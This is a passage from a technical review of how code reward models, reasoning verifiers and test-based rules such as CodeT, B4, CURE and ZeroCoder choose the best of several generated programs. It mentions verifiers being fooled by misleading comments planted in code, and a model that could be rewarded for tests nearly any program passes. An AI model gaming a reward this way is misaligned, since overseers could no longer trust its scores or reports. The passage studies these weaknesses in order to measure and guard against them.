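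Neither reward model improved Llama's score on a hard subset of BigCodeBench, in the version that describes each task in plain language. Llama scored 13.5 both with greedy decoding and with best-of-64 selection by either reward model. Its oracle score was 48.6, so the 64 samples contained a correct program for about half the problems. One reason may be that AceCoder's training questions each had to be solvable by one function without outside resources, while BigCodeBench tests the use of libraries. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward models improved the other two policy models' scores on this subset by 1 to 8 points.

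### General reward models and the choice of base model

Zeng and colleagues also compared their 7B AceCoder reward model with three general-purpose ones that ranked near the top of RewardBench, which tests how well reward models agree with preferences about chatbot answers. Each model picked the best of 16 programs from Llama, which scores 40.9 with greedy decoding. InternLM2-RM-8B scored 37.3, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.1 and Skywork-Gemma-27B scored 42.5, against 47.7 for AceCoder. Even the 27B general-purpose model improved on a single greedy program by only 1.6 points.

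The comparison is less certain because its candidates scored 30.6 on average, while Llama's programs in the main experiment averaged 36.4. If the general-purpose models chose from a weaker set of programs, that explains part of their disadvantage.

The base model mattered as much as the special training. Zeng and colleagues trained another reward model by the same method but started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When it chose among 16 of Llama's programs, it scored 41.6, less than a point above the greedy baseline and 6.1 points below the version built from Qwen2.5-Coder. When it chose among Qwen2.5-Coder's programs, it scored 54.0, below the greedy baseline of 55.2. By comparison, filtering the generated tests raised scores by at most 2.5 points.

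Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of code in Qwen2.5-Coder's original training data. The two versions may also have had different preference pairs, because AceCoder samples programs from the reward model's own base model. That should have helped the Llama version score Llama's programs, since it would have been trained on the same kinds of mistakes. It still did 6 points worse, so any such advantage did not make up for its base model's having been trained on less code.

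### The same reward models in 2026

In Zhu and colleagues' tests of CodeScaler, a newer general-purpose reward model scored slightly higher than an older one trained for code, as the importance of the base model would suggest. ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, the policy model, generated eight programs per problem at a temperature of 0.6 for LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces. The 7B AceCoder model averaged 40.48. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose successor to the Skywork models that Zeng and colleagues had easily beaten, averaged 41.17. CodeScaler-8B, which started from that Skywork model, averaged 44.15.

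The code training thus raised the score by about 3 points over the starting model. Smaller versions of CodeScaler scored below the general-purpose 8B model, with the 4B version averaging 39.82 and the 1.7B version 38.16.

Small differences between such averages mean little. Zhu and colleagues report a best-of-8 average of 42.88 for CodeScaler on the same four benchmarks in their comparison of strict and looser labels, but 44.15 in their comparison of model sizes. Only scores from the same comparison should be set side by side. The 1.27-point gap is also nearly twice the 0.69 points between the AceCoder and Skywork models, so it is safest to treat those two as about equally good.

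Zhu and colleagues also tried the reward models on HumanEval-X, which has the HumanEval problems in five programming languages, with Qwen3-8B as the policy model:

| Language | One attempt | Best of 8, Skywork | Best of 8, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| C++ | 28.0 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Java | 26.8 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| JavaScript | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Go | 21.4 | 24.4 | 25.0 |

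The CodeScaler paper concludes that its model has learned something about correctness that does not depend on the programming language. The table supports this only weakly, because the general-purpose Skywork model comes within three problems of CodeScaler, out of 164, in every language. The scores are also strangely low, given that Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, solved 68.9% of the Python problems in AceCoder's experiment. Many of Qwen3-8B's programs may have failed for reasons such as formatting, which would leave less for a reward model to detect.

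CodeScaler looks better on groups of programs from a reinforcement learning run, where its top-ranked program was correct 79.8% of the time. But those programs came from the same policy model and problem collection as its training pairs. The figure also depends on how many programs in each group were correct, so it is a poor guide to selection on new problems.

### Ranking lists of forty programs

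In *Themis*, Paul and colleagues tested many of the same reward models on longer lists of programs. For each contest problem, they collected 40 programs in C++, Java or Python from several open models, ran them on the problem's tests, and compared the results with each reward model's ranking. Hits@10 measures how well a reward model places fully correct programs in its top ten. The second measure is the correlation between the model's ranking and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one.

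The table gives the Python results. Its first column comes from a different test, the correctness part of Paul and colleagues' benchmark, which checks whether the reward model scores the better of two programs higher.

| Reward model | Correctness pairs (%) | Hits@10 (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 97.4 | 0.50 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 96.3 | 0.44 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 96.4 | 0.44 |
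| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 91.4 | 0.39 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 29.3 | 0.13 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 35.5 | −0.01 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 22.3 | 0.34 |

A model could do well on pairs and still do poorly on lists. Athene-RM-70B, a large general-purpose model, was as good as CodeScaler on pairs, but on lists it did hardly better than a random ordering, which would put any given program in the top ten 25% of the time. Both AceCoder models were also close to chance. This is a reason to distrust the usual pairwise benchmarks when choosing a reward model for best-of-N selection.

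The collapse of the AceCoder models is hard to reconcile with the other results. The 7B model orders 82.5% of the correctness pairs properly and performed about as well as the Skywork model in best-of-8 selection, so it can tell good programs from bad ones to some extent. One likely cause is that the 40 programs come from several models. AceCoder's training pairs contain programs from a single model, so the reward model had little chance to learn to ignore differences in style between models. This difficulty does not arise in best-of-N selection, where one policy model writes all the candidates. The ranking test is therefore harder in this respect than best-of-N selection, the usual use of these reward models. It is more lenient in another respect, because best-of-N selection submits only the top program, so a correct program in tenth place is of no use.

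CodeScaler matched Themis-RM-8B on these lists with far less training data. It used about 53,000 preference pairs derived from tests, while Themis-RM-8B used more than 350,000 pairs of code. The larger dataset also covers eight languages and qualities other than correctness, and this breadth helped Themis-RM-8B on other comparisons. On pairs about running speed, it chose the better program 83.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for CodeScaler-8B and 50% expected by chance.

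### Languages other than Python

AceCoder's questions are all in Python, so its usefulness for other languages depends on how well a reward model trained on Python transfers to them. Paul and colleagues trained four versions of their 8B model on 50,000 pairs each, varying only the languages. The version trained on all eight languages averaged 85.3% over the whole benchmark, compared with 84.9% for the one trained only on the languages with the most available code, 81.4% for the one trained on Java alone, and 78.6% for the one trained on Python alone.

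The version trained on Python did nearly as well on Ruby and JavaScript as on Python, where it scored 86.0%. On C, C#, C++, Go and Java it scored between 69.5% and 73.5%. Paul and colleagues attribute this gap to the languages' type systems. Python, Ruby and JavaScript check types while a program runs, whereas the other five languages require types to be fixed beforehand. Training on Java transferred better than training on Python to most of those five.

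The version trained on all eight languages scored 85.2% on Python, less than a point below the version trained only on Python. A developer who expects to judge programs in several languages therefore has little reason to train on just one, apart from the difficulty of setting up test environments for the others.

### Verifiers that reason before choosing

All the reward models so far read a program once and output a number. A language model can instead reason in writing about the candidates before judging them, for example by tracing what a program does on a small input. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) measured how much this helps. Its verifiers read a problem and a list of programs, reason in text, and name the best program. They are not code reward models in the strict sense, because they compare programs instead of scoring each one, but they serve the same purpose without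 running code.

Each list contains two to five programs by the same model, exactly one of which passes every test. All list lengths are equally common, so random choice succeeds 32.1% of the time. The problems come from CodeContests+, which has machine-written tests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems whose tests had accepted more than 90% of known correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of known wrong ones.

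The training lists are easy. The programs come from models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and every wrong program fails at least half the tests. For evaluation there are four sets, all with new problems:

- lists like those in training
- lists with programs by stronger models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters
- lists in which the wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests
- lists with misleading additions, such as a comment on a wrong program claiming that it is the official solution, or a comment on the correct one claiming that it contains an error

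Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained the verifiers by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the correct program. They varied the verifier's size and maximum reasoning length in tokens. As a final check, they had the verifiers select among 16 programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. A random candidate solved 15.6% of these problems, and the oracle score was 26.2%.

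| Reasoning | Lists, 1.5B | Lists, 7B | Lists, 14B | Best of 16, 1.5B | Best of 16, 7B | Best of 16, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Long, up to 4,096 tokens | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 | 18.1 | 21.0 | 22.3 |
| Long, up to 8,192 tokens | 42.6 | 56.8 | 68.9 | 19.8 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Long, up to 16,384 tokens | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 24.8 |

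Reasoning helped large verifiers much more than small ones. With short explanations, the 14B verifier was barely better than the 7B one on the lists and no better in best-of-16 selection. The 14B verifier recovered 28% of the gap between a random candidate's score and the oracle score with short explanations, and 87% with the longest reasoning.

The reasoning does not explain all of that difference. The verifiers with short explanations started from ordinary Qwen2.5 models, while the others started from versions that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The rows with different token limits share the same starting model. From the lowest limit to the highest, the 14B verifier gained 18 points on the lists and 2.6 points in best-of-16 selection. Each best-of-16 score is also uncertain by about ±2.6 points, although verifiers choosing among the same candidates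 can be compared more precisely.

AceCoder's 7B reward model recovered 32% of the gap between the average candidate's score and the oracle score for the same policy model on LiveCodeBench. The difference between 32% and 87% suggests that long reasoning helps a great deal, but the experiments also differ in the number of candidates, the temperature and the set of problems.

On the separate list sets, the 14B verifier with the longest reasoning scored 88.0% on lists like those in training, 83.7% on lists with stronger models' programs, 83.7% on lists with misleading additions, and 66.8% on lists where the wrong programs were nearly correct. With short explanations, the corresponding scores were 63.5%, 55.1%, 54.2% and 44.2%. At least within this range of models, stronger policy models therefore lowered scores less than near misses did. Near misses are common in best-of-N selection. Since all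 the training lists were easy, it is an open question how much training on hard ones would help a large verifier, though adding them to the training data did not help at 1.5 billion parameters.

Comments can also fool ordinary reward models. Paul and colleagues tested several on pairs from the set with misleading additions, where chance is 50%. On the Python pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B chose correctly 57.7% of the time, AceCodeRM-7B 63.0%, CodeScaler-8B 75.4% and Themis-RM-32B 83.0%. Candidates in a normal best-of-N test rarely contain false claims about their own code, so this weakness would hardly affect the score.

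*Themis* and *Aletheia* tested different kinds of reasoning models, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. *Themis* reports that reward models that reason in text did badly on its benchmark. R3-Qwen3-14B, for instance, got 56.8% of the correctness pairs right, far behind much smaller models that output a number directly. These reasoning models judged each program alone and then wrote down a score. Such scores are coarse, so two programs often get the same one and the model fails to choose between them. The verifiers in *Aletheia* avoid ties because they see all the programs together and must name one. They were also trained for exactly this task.

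Training the 14B verifier with the longest reasoning limit cost about $37 per step, compared with $9.50 with short explanations, and each choice can require thousands of tokens. Training it on a fixed collection of good and bad answers, instead of fresh ones, cost about $7 per step, and it reached 73.9% on the lists. The same method failed with the 1.5B verifier because its output often ran too long and contained a readable answer only 43% of the time.

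Venkatkrishna and colleagues also used the best-of-16 check to test which benchmark best predicts selection performance. Among 37 pairs of verifiers whose best-of-16 scores differed by more than chance would explain, accuracy on their own lists ranked 94.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 70.3% for the correctness part of the *Themis* benchmark. This agrees with Athene-RM-70B's poor results on lists, but the verifiers had trained on lists and contest problems, which favours the list benchmark.

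### Selection among programs by models from 2026

None of these experiments uses a leading model from 2026 to write the candidates. The closest test, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) by Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses a different kind of selector, an AI agent based on Qwen-Plus. The agent inspects each candidate, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. The researchers gave it instructions but did not train it for this job.

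The candidates are whole software projects, each built from a written specification for one of 104 tasks in the NL2Repo benchmark. The models that generated them include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, MiniMax M2.5, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. For each task the Qwen Team kept up to four projects, chosen to have widely different scores on the benchmark tests.

Since a large project rarely passes every test, the usual best-of-N score would be of little use. The Qwen Team instead defines best-of-N accuracy as the share of tasks on which the agent picks the project with the highest test score. It also measures regret, the difference between the highest available test score and the score of the project picked, averaged over all tasks. If the four projects for a task score 0.9, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.2, picking either the second or the last counts as a miss for accuracy, but the regret for that task is 0.05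 for the second and 0.7 for the last.

The Qwen Team tried five versions of the instructions, each meant to correct a fault in the one before:

| Version | Main change | Accuracy (%) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9 | 0.086 |
| 2 | check that the whole project works | 63.9 | 0.088 |
| 3 | do not repair the code or excuse its faults | 62.4 | 0.081 |
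| 4 | read only the relevant files | 67.4 | 0.089 |
| 5 | much more detailed rules | 59.6 | 0.098 |

Random choice among four projects would pick the best one about a quarter of the time, so every version did far better than chance. Even the best version missed the top project on a third of the tasks, although the candidates had been chosen to differ. Four candidates from a single model would usually be harder to tell apart.

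The Qwen Team adopted version 4 because it had the highest accuracy and the best agreement with the test scores overall, but its regret was no lower than version 1's. The later instructions led to fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were worse. The average regret per miss (regret divided by the share of misses) was 0.20 with version 1 and 0.27 with version 4. With 104 tasks, each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the order of the middle versions could easily change in a repeat.

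## Choosing a program by running generated tests

The agent in the Qwen Team's experiment runs its own tests, but then gives each project an overall score. Ordinary test-based selection uses a fixed rule, rather than judgment, to pick a candidate from a table showing which candidates passed which generated tests.

### The table of passes and failures

The following table is an invented example that reuses the problem of finding the second-largest distinct value, with new candidates. A, B and C are correct, but D does not remove repeats. The language model that wrote the tests made the same mistake in tests 4 and 5, where the correct answers are 2 and 1.

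| Test | Input | Expected output | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 4 | 4 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | −1, −4 | −4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | 9, 2, 9 | 9 (wrong) | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 5 | 7, 7, 1 | 7 (wrong) | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| **Tests passed** | | | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The selection rule is given only the passes and failures, not which tests are wrong. The simplest rule, often called MaxPass, selects the candidate that passes the most tests. Here it selects D, with 4 passes against 3.

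CodeT also considers how many candidates agree. Chen and colleagues group candidates that pass exactly the same tests, and score each group by its size times the number of tests its members pass. A, B and C form a group with a score of 3 × 3 = 9, while D alone scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks one of the correct programs. The rule relies on wrong programs usually failing in different ways, which keeps their groups small.

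If the policy model also writes E and F, which make the same mistake as D, the group of D, E and F scores 3 × 4 = 12 against 9 for the correct programs, and CodeT picks a wrong program too. Sampling more candidates in the same proportions would not help, because 300 programs of each kind would score 1,200 and 900 on the same five tests. CodeT picks a correct program here only if programs with D's mistake are less than three-quarters as common as correct ones.

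Agreement between programs and tests is good evidence of correctness only if their errors are largely independent. If the same model writes both, they can all contain the same misinterpretation of the problem, and each new sample that repeats it makes the wrong answer look better supported. AceCoder's filter has the same weakness.

Ranking programs by CodeT's score instead of by tests passed can help or hurt. The score multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of generated tests they pass. One HumanEval problem asks for a program that checks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. Chen and colleagues found 61 correct programs that passed 218 tests, and 30 that wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226. Counting passes would select a wrong program, but CodeT scores the correct group higher, at 13,298 to 6,780. In another problem, the sorting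 order depends on the sum of the first and last values. Three correct programs passed 158 tests, and four that wrongly added up all the values passed 138. Counting passes would select a correct program, but CodeT scores the wrong group higher, at 552 to 474.

On 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems, one of the weaker Codex models wrote at least one correct program, but CodeT ranked an incorrect one first. Chen and colleagues read through these cases and attributed about 20% to ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases or missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

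Better tests can increase the number of problems solved from the same candidate programs. On MBPP, the small open model InCoder solved 34.4% of problems when CodeT used InCoder's own tests and 50.3% when it used tests from the strongest Codex model.

### B4 and its assumptions

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, replaced CodeT's product with a probability calculation. For each group of candidates with the same passes, B4 supposes that these candidates are the correct ones and that the tests they pass are the correct tests. It then scores how well this fits the whole table. The calculation rests on three assumptions:

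- All correct programs pass exactly the same tests, namely the correct ones.
- Whether a program is correct is independent of whether a test is correct.
- A wrong program's result on a test depends only on whether the test is correct. It passes a correct test with some unknown probability θ₁ and a wrong test with probability θ₀.

Suppose there are N candidates and M tests, and a group of k candidates passes t tests. The other candidates pass n₁ of their m₁ runs on those t tests, and n₀ of their m₀ runs on the remaining tests. The approximate score, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, restate as a product of four Beta functions, is

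score = B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) · B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β₀) · B(k + α, N − k + 1) · B(t + α, M − t + 1)

The Beta function, B(a, b) = ∫₀¹ θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) dθ, appears because the true rates are unknown. If wrong programs pass correct tests at rate θ₁, a particular pattern of n₁ passes and m₁ − n₁ failures has probability θ₁^n₁ (1 − θ₁)^(m₁−n₁). Averaging this over all values of θ₁ gives the first factor.

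The constants α and β₀ encode prior beliefs. A large α favours groups with many candidates and many passed tests, as CodeT does. A large β₀ assumes that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, since a program would need the specific flaw that produces the test's incorrect expected output. Chen and colleagues checked this on HumanEval with five models and found that θ₀ was close to zero for most problems, while θ₁ was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

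With both constants set to 10, the group of A, B and C in the illustration scores about 15,000 times higher than D alone. When E and F join D, the wrong group scores about 13 times higher than the correct one. If A, B and C are correct, three wrong programs each passed two wrong tests, giving six passes that B4 treats as unlikely. If D, E and F are correct, there are only three such passes, all on test 1. The belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests therefore penalizes the correct group, and a larger β₀ increases the penalty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that misread problems can raise θ₀ and that similar wrong programs may violate the third assumption.

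### How the rules compare

Chen and colleagues compared the rules on problems with at least one correct and one wrong candidate. The same model wrote the candidates and the tests, 100 of each per problem for HumanEval and MBPP and 50 of each for APPS. "Largest group" ignores the number of tests passed, and the B4 column uses β₀ = 100,000 and α = 1,000. The numbers are the percentages of problems solved:

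| Problems and model | Random choice | Most tests passed | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5 | 28.6 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3 | 58.2 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| MBPP, Codex | 55.1 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| APPS introductory, Codex | 36.2 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
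| APPS competition, Codex | 7.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

Choosing the program that passes the most generated tests did worse than random choice for two of the models on HumanEval. Choosing from the largest group of candidates did worse than random choice on the competition problems, where few candidates are correct and those in the largest group usually share a mistake. B4 improved on CodeT most on these hard problems.

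Chen and colleagues also proved when the simpler rules work. Choosing the program that passes the most tests works if there are enough correct tests, but each additional wrong candidate makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass as many tests as the correct ones. CodeT improves with more candidates if correct programs are common enough, and otherwise gets worse.

B4 is an approximation because it treats each group as wholly correct or wholly wrong, though two programs can pass the same generated tests when only one is correct. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) calculates the exact probability that each candidate is correct under B4's model. The exact calculation never changed the choice on 807 existing tables of results, with three standard settings of the constants. It also never changed the choice on 1,345 further tables from *CoSPlay* (2026), a method in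 which programs and tests improve each other at selection time without training.

Any improvement at those settings must therefore come from better tests or better assumptions, not from more precise arithmetic. In 156 of the CoSPlay tables, Cai found candidates that passed all the available held-out tests but differed in which generated tests they passed. If those candidates are correct, B4's first assumption is false for them. But each problem had at most eight available held-out tests, so some of the candidates may be wrong.

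### CodeRM-8B: training a model to write tests

Ma and colleagues kept the simplest rule, choosing the program that passes the most tests, and focused on improving the tests. They trained their test generator, CodeRM-8B, from Llama-3.1-8B on examples of good tests. The training problems came from TACO and a collection of coding instructions, both of which include solutions. They used Llama-3.1-70B to remove problems that are hard to test, such as those involving randomness or the current time, and then to write tests for the rest.

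The researchers ran each test on the known solution. If the solution failed, they gave the 70B model the result and had it correct the expected outputs, because sampling new tests produced few valid ones on hard problems. They also had a weaker model write wrong programs, and dropped tests that did not reject them. On MBPP+, training without this last filter raised the selection score from 63.3 to 65.0, and training with it raised the score to 66.3.

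For the main experiment, each policy model wrote 100 candidates per problem and each test generator wrote 100 tests. A "test" here is a bundle of several inputs with expected outputs, and a candidate must get all of them right to pass. The table compares a random candidate with the one that passed the most tests:

| Benchmark and method | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
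| HumanEval+, random candidate | 53.58 | 73.74 | 67.83 | 82.96 |
| HumanEval+, tests by Llama-3.1-70B | 72.04 | 78.54 | 79.76 | 85.45 |
| HumanEval+, tests by CodeRM-8B | 72.01 | 78.69 | 78.01 | 86.38 |
| MBPP+, random candidate | 49.20 | 69.33 | 70.53 | 71.59 |
| MBPP+, tests by CodeRM-8B | 66.71 | 72.44 | 75.96 | 75.20 |
| LiveCodeBench, random candidate | 11.98 | 25.30 | 20.55 | 34.83 |
| LiveCodeBench, tests by CodeRM-8B | 15.21 | 27.73 | 21.76 | 39.20 |

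CodeRM-8B's tests were about as useful as those of the 70B model that wrote its training examples. Using them to choose among Llama3-8B's programs raised the HumanEval+ score by 18.4 points. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were only 1.2 to 4.4 points, or two to seven more of the 168 problems solved. Presumably the gains were smaller partly because few of the candidate programs for these problems are correct. Expected outputs are also harder to work out for contest problems.

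CodeT did worse here than choosing the program that passed the most tests. It scored 65.3 for Llama3-8B on HumanEval+, even though it used tests written by the 70B model. In the B4 experiments, CodeT had usually done much better than counting passes. The reversal fits the theory that counting passes works once enough tests are correct, but the form of the tests also differed, because each CodeT test was a single input rather than a bundle.

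### When extra tests help

In a preliminary experiment with 200 candidates per problem, Ma and colleagues increased the number of tests from 1 to 100, which improved selection for every combination of models. Gemma-2-27B's tests were much worse than Llama-3.1-70B's when each model wrote one, but about as good when each wrote 100, perhaps because Gemma's were more varied.

The researchers then sorted the problems with at least one correct candidate into five groups by the share of candidates that were correct. Extra tests helped most on the hardest problems, where few candidates are correct and it takes more tests to tell them from the many wrong ones. On easy problems, most candidates are correct, so even a poor selection method usually picks a correct one.

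Ma and colleagues tried writing more tests for hard problems and fewer for easy ones. They trained a small network to predict a problem's difficulty from the policy model's internal activations, and divided a fixed budget of tests accordingly. The largest improvement over an equal division was about half a point, on MBPP+. On HumanEval+, even using the true difficulty instead of the prediction helped little. They suspect the allocation formula, 1 − (1 − λ)^b, which gives the probability that at least one of b attempts succeeds if each succeeds with probability λ. This is the right quantity for deciding how many programs to write, but it does not measure how much another test would help.

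### Why false accepts rose while accuracy improved

Ma and colleagues also measured how well the tests classify programs by Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval+. They define the "false acceptance rate" as the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that tests accept. The last two columns below convert their results to the definitions used here:

| Test writer | Tests | Accuracy | Accepted programs that are wrong | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
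|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | one | 60.0% | 13.7% | 6% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 combined | 74.2% | 20.4% | 21% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | one | 73.7% | 11.1% | 8% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 combined | 78.3% | 17.2% | 18% | 25% |
| CodeRM-8B | one | 69.6% | 11.2% | 7% | 50% |
| CodeRM-8B | 100 combined | 80.5% | 16.5% | 18% | 21% |

A single test generated by CodeRM-8B rejects half of all correct programs, because each test checks several outputs and one wrong expected output is enough to fail a program. It also rejects nearly all incorrect programs, though some fail because of a wrong expected output rather than a bug in the program.

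When tests are combined, a program is accepted if no other candidate for the problem passes more of them, so it can fail several mistaken tests and still be accepted. But at least one candidate is always accepted, even if all of them are wrong, and wrong programs can tie with correct ones. Of every 1,000 programs, about 536 are correct. Going from one test to 100 reduces the number of correct programs rejected from about 270 to 112 and increases the number of wrong programs accepted from about 33 to 84, so total errors fall by more than a third.

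That trade helps best-of-N selection, which needs a correct program to rank first. But a developer who would rather submit nothing than a wrong program might prefer the strict single test, because the share of accepted programs that are correct limits what such a selector can achieve.

### CURE: one model learns to write programs and tests

CodeRM-8B's training required known solutions. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method designed to train without them. A single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each training problem and learns from the results of running the programs against the tests. CURE still needs trusted tests for each problem to determine which of the 16 programs are correct.

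A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. If all the correct programs pass a generated test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. A test that every program passes therefore has a reward of zero.

The reward comes from an analysis of when counting passes works. Let q be the share of generated tests that are correct, with θ₁ and θ₀ as in B4. A correct program gains a lead over a wrong one on a correct test that the wrong one fails, and loses ground on a wrong test that the wrong one passes. Its average lead per test is

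μ = q(1 − θ₁) − (1 − q)θ₀

If results on different tests are independent, more tests make the ranking of the two programs more reliable when μ is positive and less reliable when it is negative. After training with CURE's reward, Wang and colleagues measured θ₁ at 36.5% and θ₀ at 9.1%. With these values, μ is positive as long as more than about one test in eight is correct, which helps explain why counting passes can work even when many tests are wrong. But these values are averages over many wrong programs, and a particular program's can be far worse. In the illustration, D passes two of the three correct tests and both wrong ones, so μ is 0.6 × ⅓ − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would increase D's lead.

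Wang and colleagues trained three models on 4,500 contest problems. The table shows percentages before and after training, with selection among 16 programs by 16 of the model's own tests:

| Starting model and benchmark | Correct tests | Single program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LiveCodeBench | 28.6 → 57.7 | 26.9 → 31.2 | 32.6 → 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
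| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 50.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CodeForces | 18.9 → 45.6 | 5.4 → 8.2 | 8.9 → 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CodeForces | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeForces | 54.1 → 65.8 | 28.8 → 30.9 | 38.5 → 40.2 |

The tests became far more accurate, but selection improved much less. Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering, gained 36 points in test accuracy on LiveCodeBench but only 0.6 points in best-of-16 selection. A correct test is useful only if some of the wrong programs fail it, and a strong model's wrong programs probably pass most easy tests.

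Some of the improvement for the two Qwen2.5 models also comes from better programs. To isolate the effect of the tests, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the programs. Averaged over five benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.3 with a single program, 48.3 when it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, and 53.8 when the trained 4B model wrote the tests. For GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model, replacing its own tests with the 4B model's added only 1.8 points.

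Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B for 150 steps with rewards only from the trained 4B model's tests. Its programs, tests and best-of-16 selection improved about as much as they did with rewards from trusted tests. They call this label-free reinforcement learning, although the 4B model had earlier been trained using trusted tests.

### ZeroCoder: training without trusted tests

Fan and colleagues removed the trusted tests from both stages. In ZeroCoder, one model again writes both the programs and the tests, eight of each per problem. A selection rule (MaxPass, CodeT or B4) then picks the programs that are probably correct. Those programs get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

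A test earns a point if a program chosen at random from the selected ones passes it. It earns more for detecting mutants, which are copies of that program with small deliberate changes, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. Without the reward for detecting mutants, the model could be rewarded for tests that almost any program passes. A filter applied before training removes problems on which all programs have the same test results, because those results give no basis for preferring one program. This left about 1,000 to 1,400 of the 5,000 APPS training problems.

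The table gives the average score for a single program by each trained model:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Rewards from a fixed set of generated tests | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| New tests each time, but no training in writing them | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder with MaxPass | 18.8 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
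| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 20.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder with B4 (β₀ = 10,000) | 19.5 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| ZeroCoder with adjusted B4 and 10 labelled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Trusted solutions and tests | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

Rewards from the model's own tests lowered the score when the model did not also learn to write better tests. Fan and colleagues think the initial tests were too weak to separate correct programs from plausible wrong ones. These two baselines also used strict binary labels, while ZeroCoder's selection rules tolerate some wrong expected outputs. This difference may account for part of ZeroCoder's advantage.

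As training went on, the fixed rules sometimes selected more wrong programs, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. The constants in B4, for example, may suit the early programs and tests but not the later ones. To correct this, they try 80 combinations of α and β₀ before each training step and use the one that selects best on 10 problems with trusted solutions and tests. The resulting scores are close to those from training with trusted solutions and tests throughout.

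The size of this last improvement is uncertain. When Fan and colleagues gave the ordinary version of B4 the same 10 labelled problems as extra training data, the 7B model's score dropped from 39.8 to 37.1. Adding labels should not lower the score, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. Two of the six results in each average also come from only 60 problems. The importance of the reward for detecting mutants appears clearer, since the 7B model's score fell from 42.2 to 35.3 without it.

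ZeroCoder avoids the cost of labels, but running the candidates and the mutants took 83% of the time in each training step.

### Newer test generators

Newer methods generate tests meant to expose particular mistakes. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a generator that takes one candidate at a time and writes several tests for it. The system then pools the tests and runs every candidate on all of them. Given D, the generator could write a test with repeats that exposes the missing step. It could also copy D's mistake into the expected output, so training checks the tests against a known correct solution.

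*ExecCritic* (2026) extends the approach to repairs in large software projects. Its training rewards tests that correct repairs pass and wrong ones fail. If a run breaks down for a technical reason, the method discards that training example instead of counting it as a successful rejection. This avoids the problem Zeng and colleagues had with missing packages.

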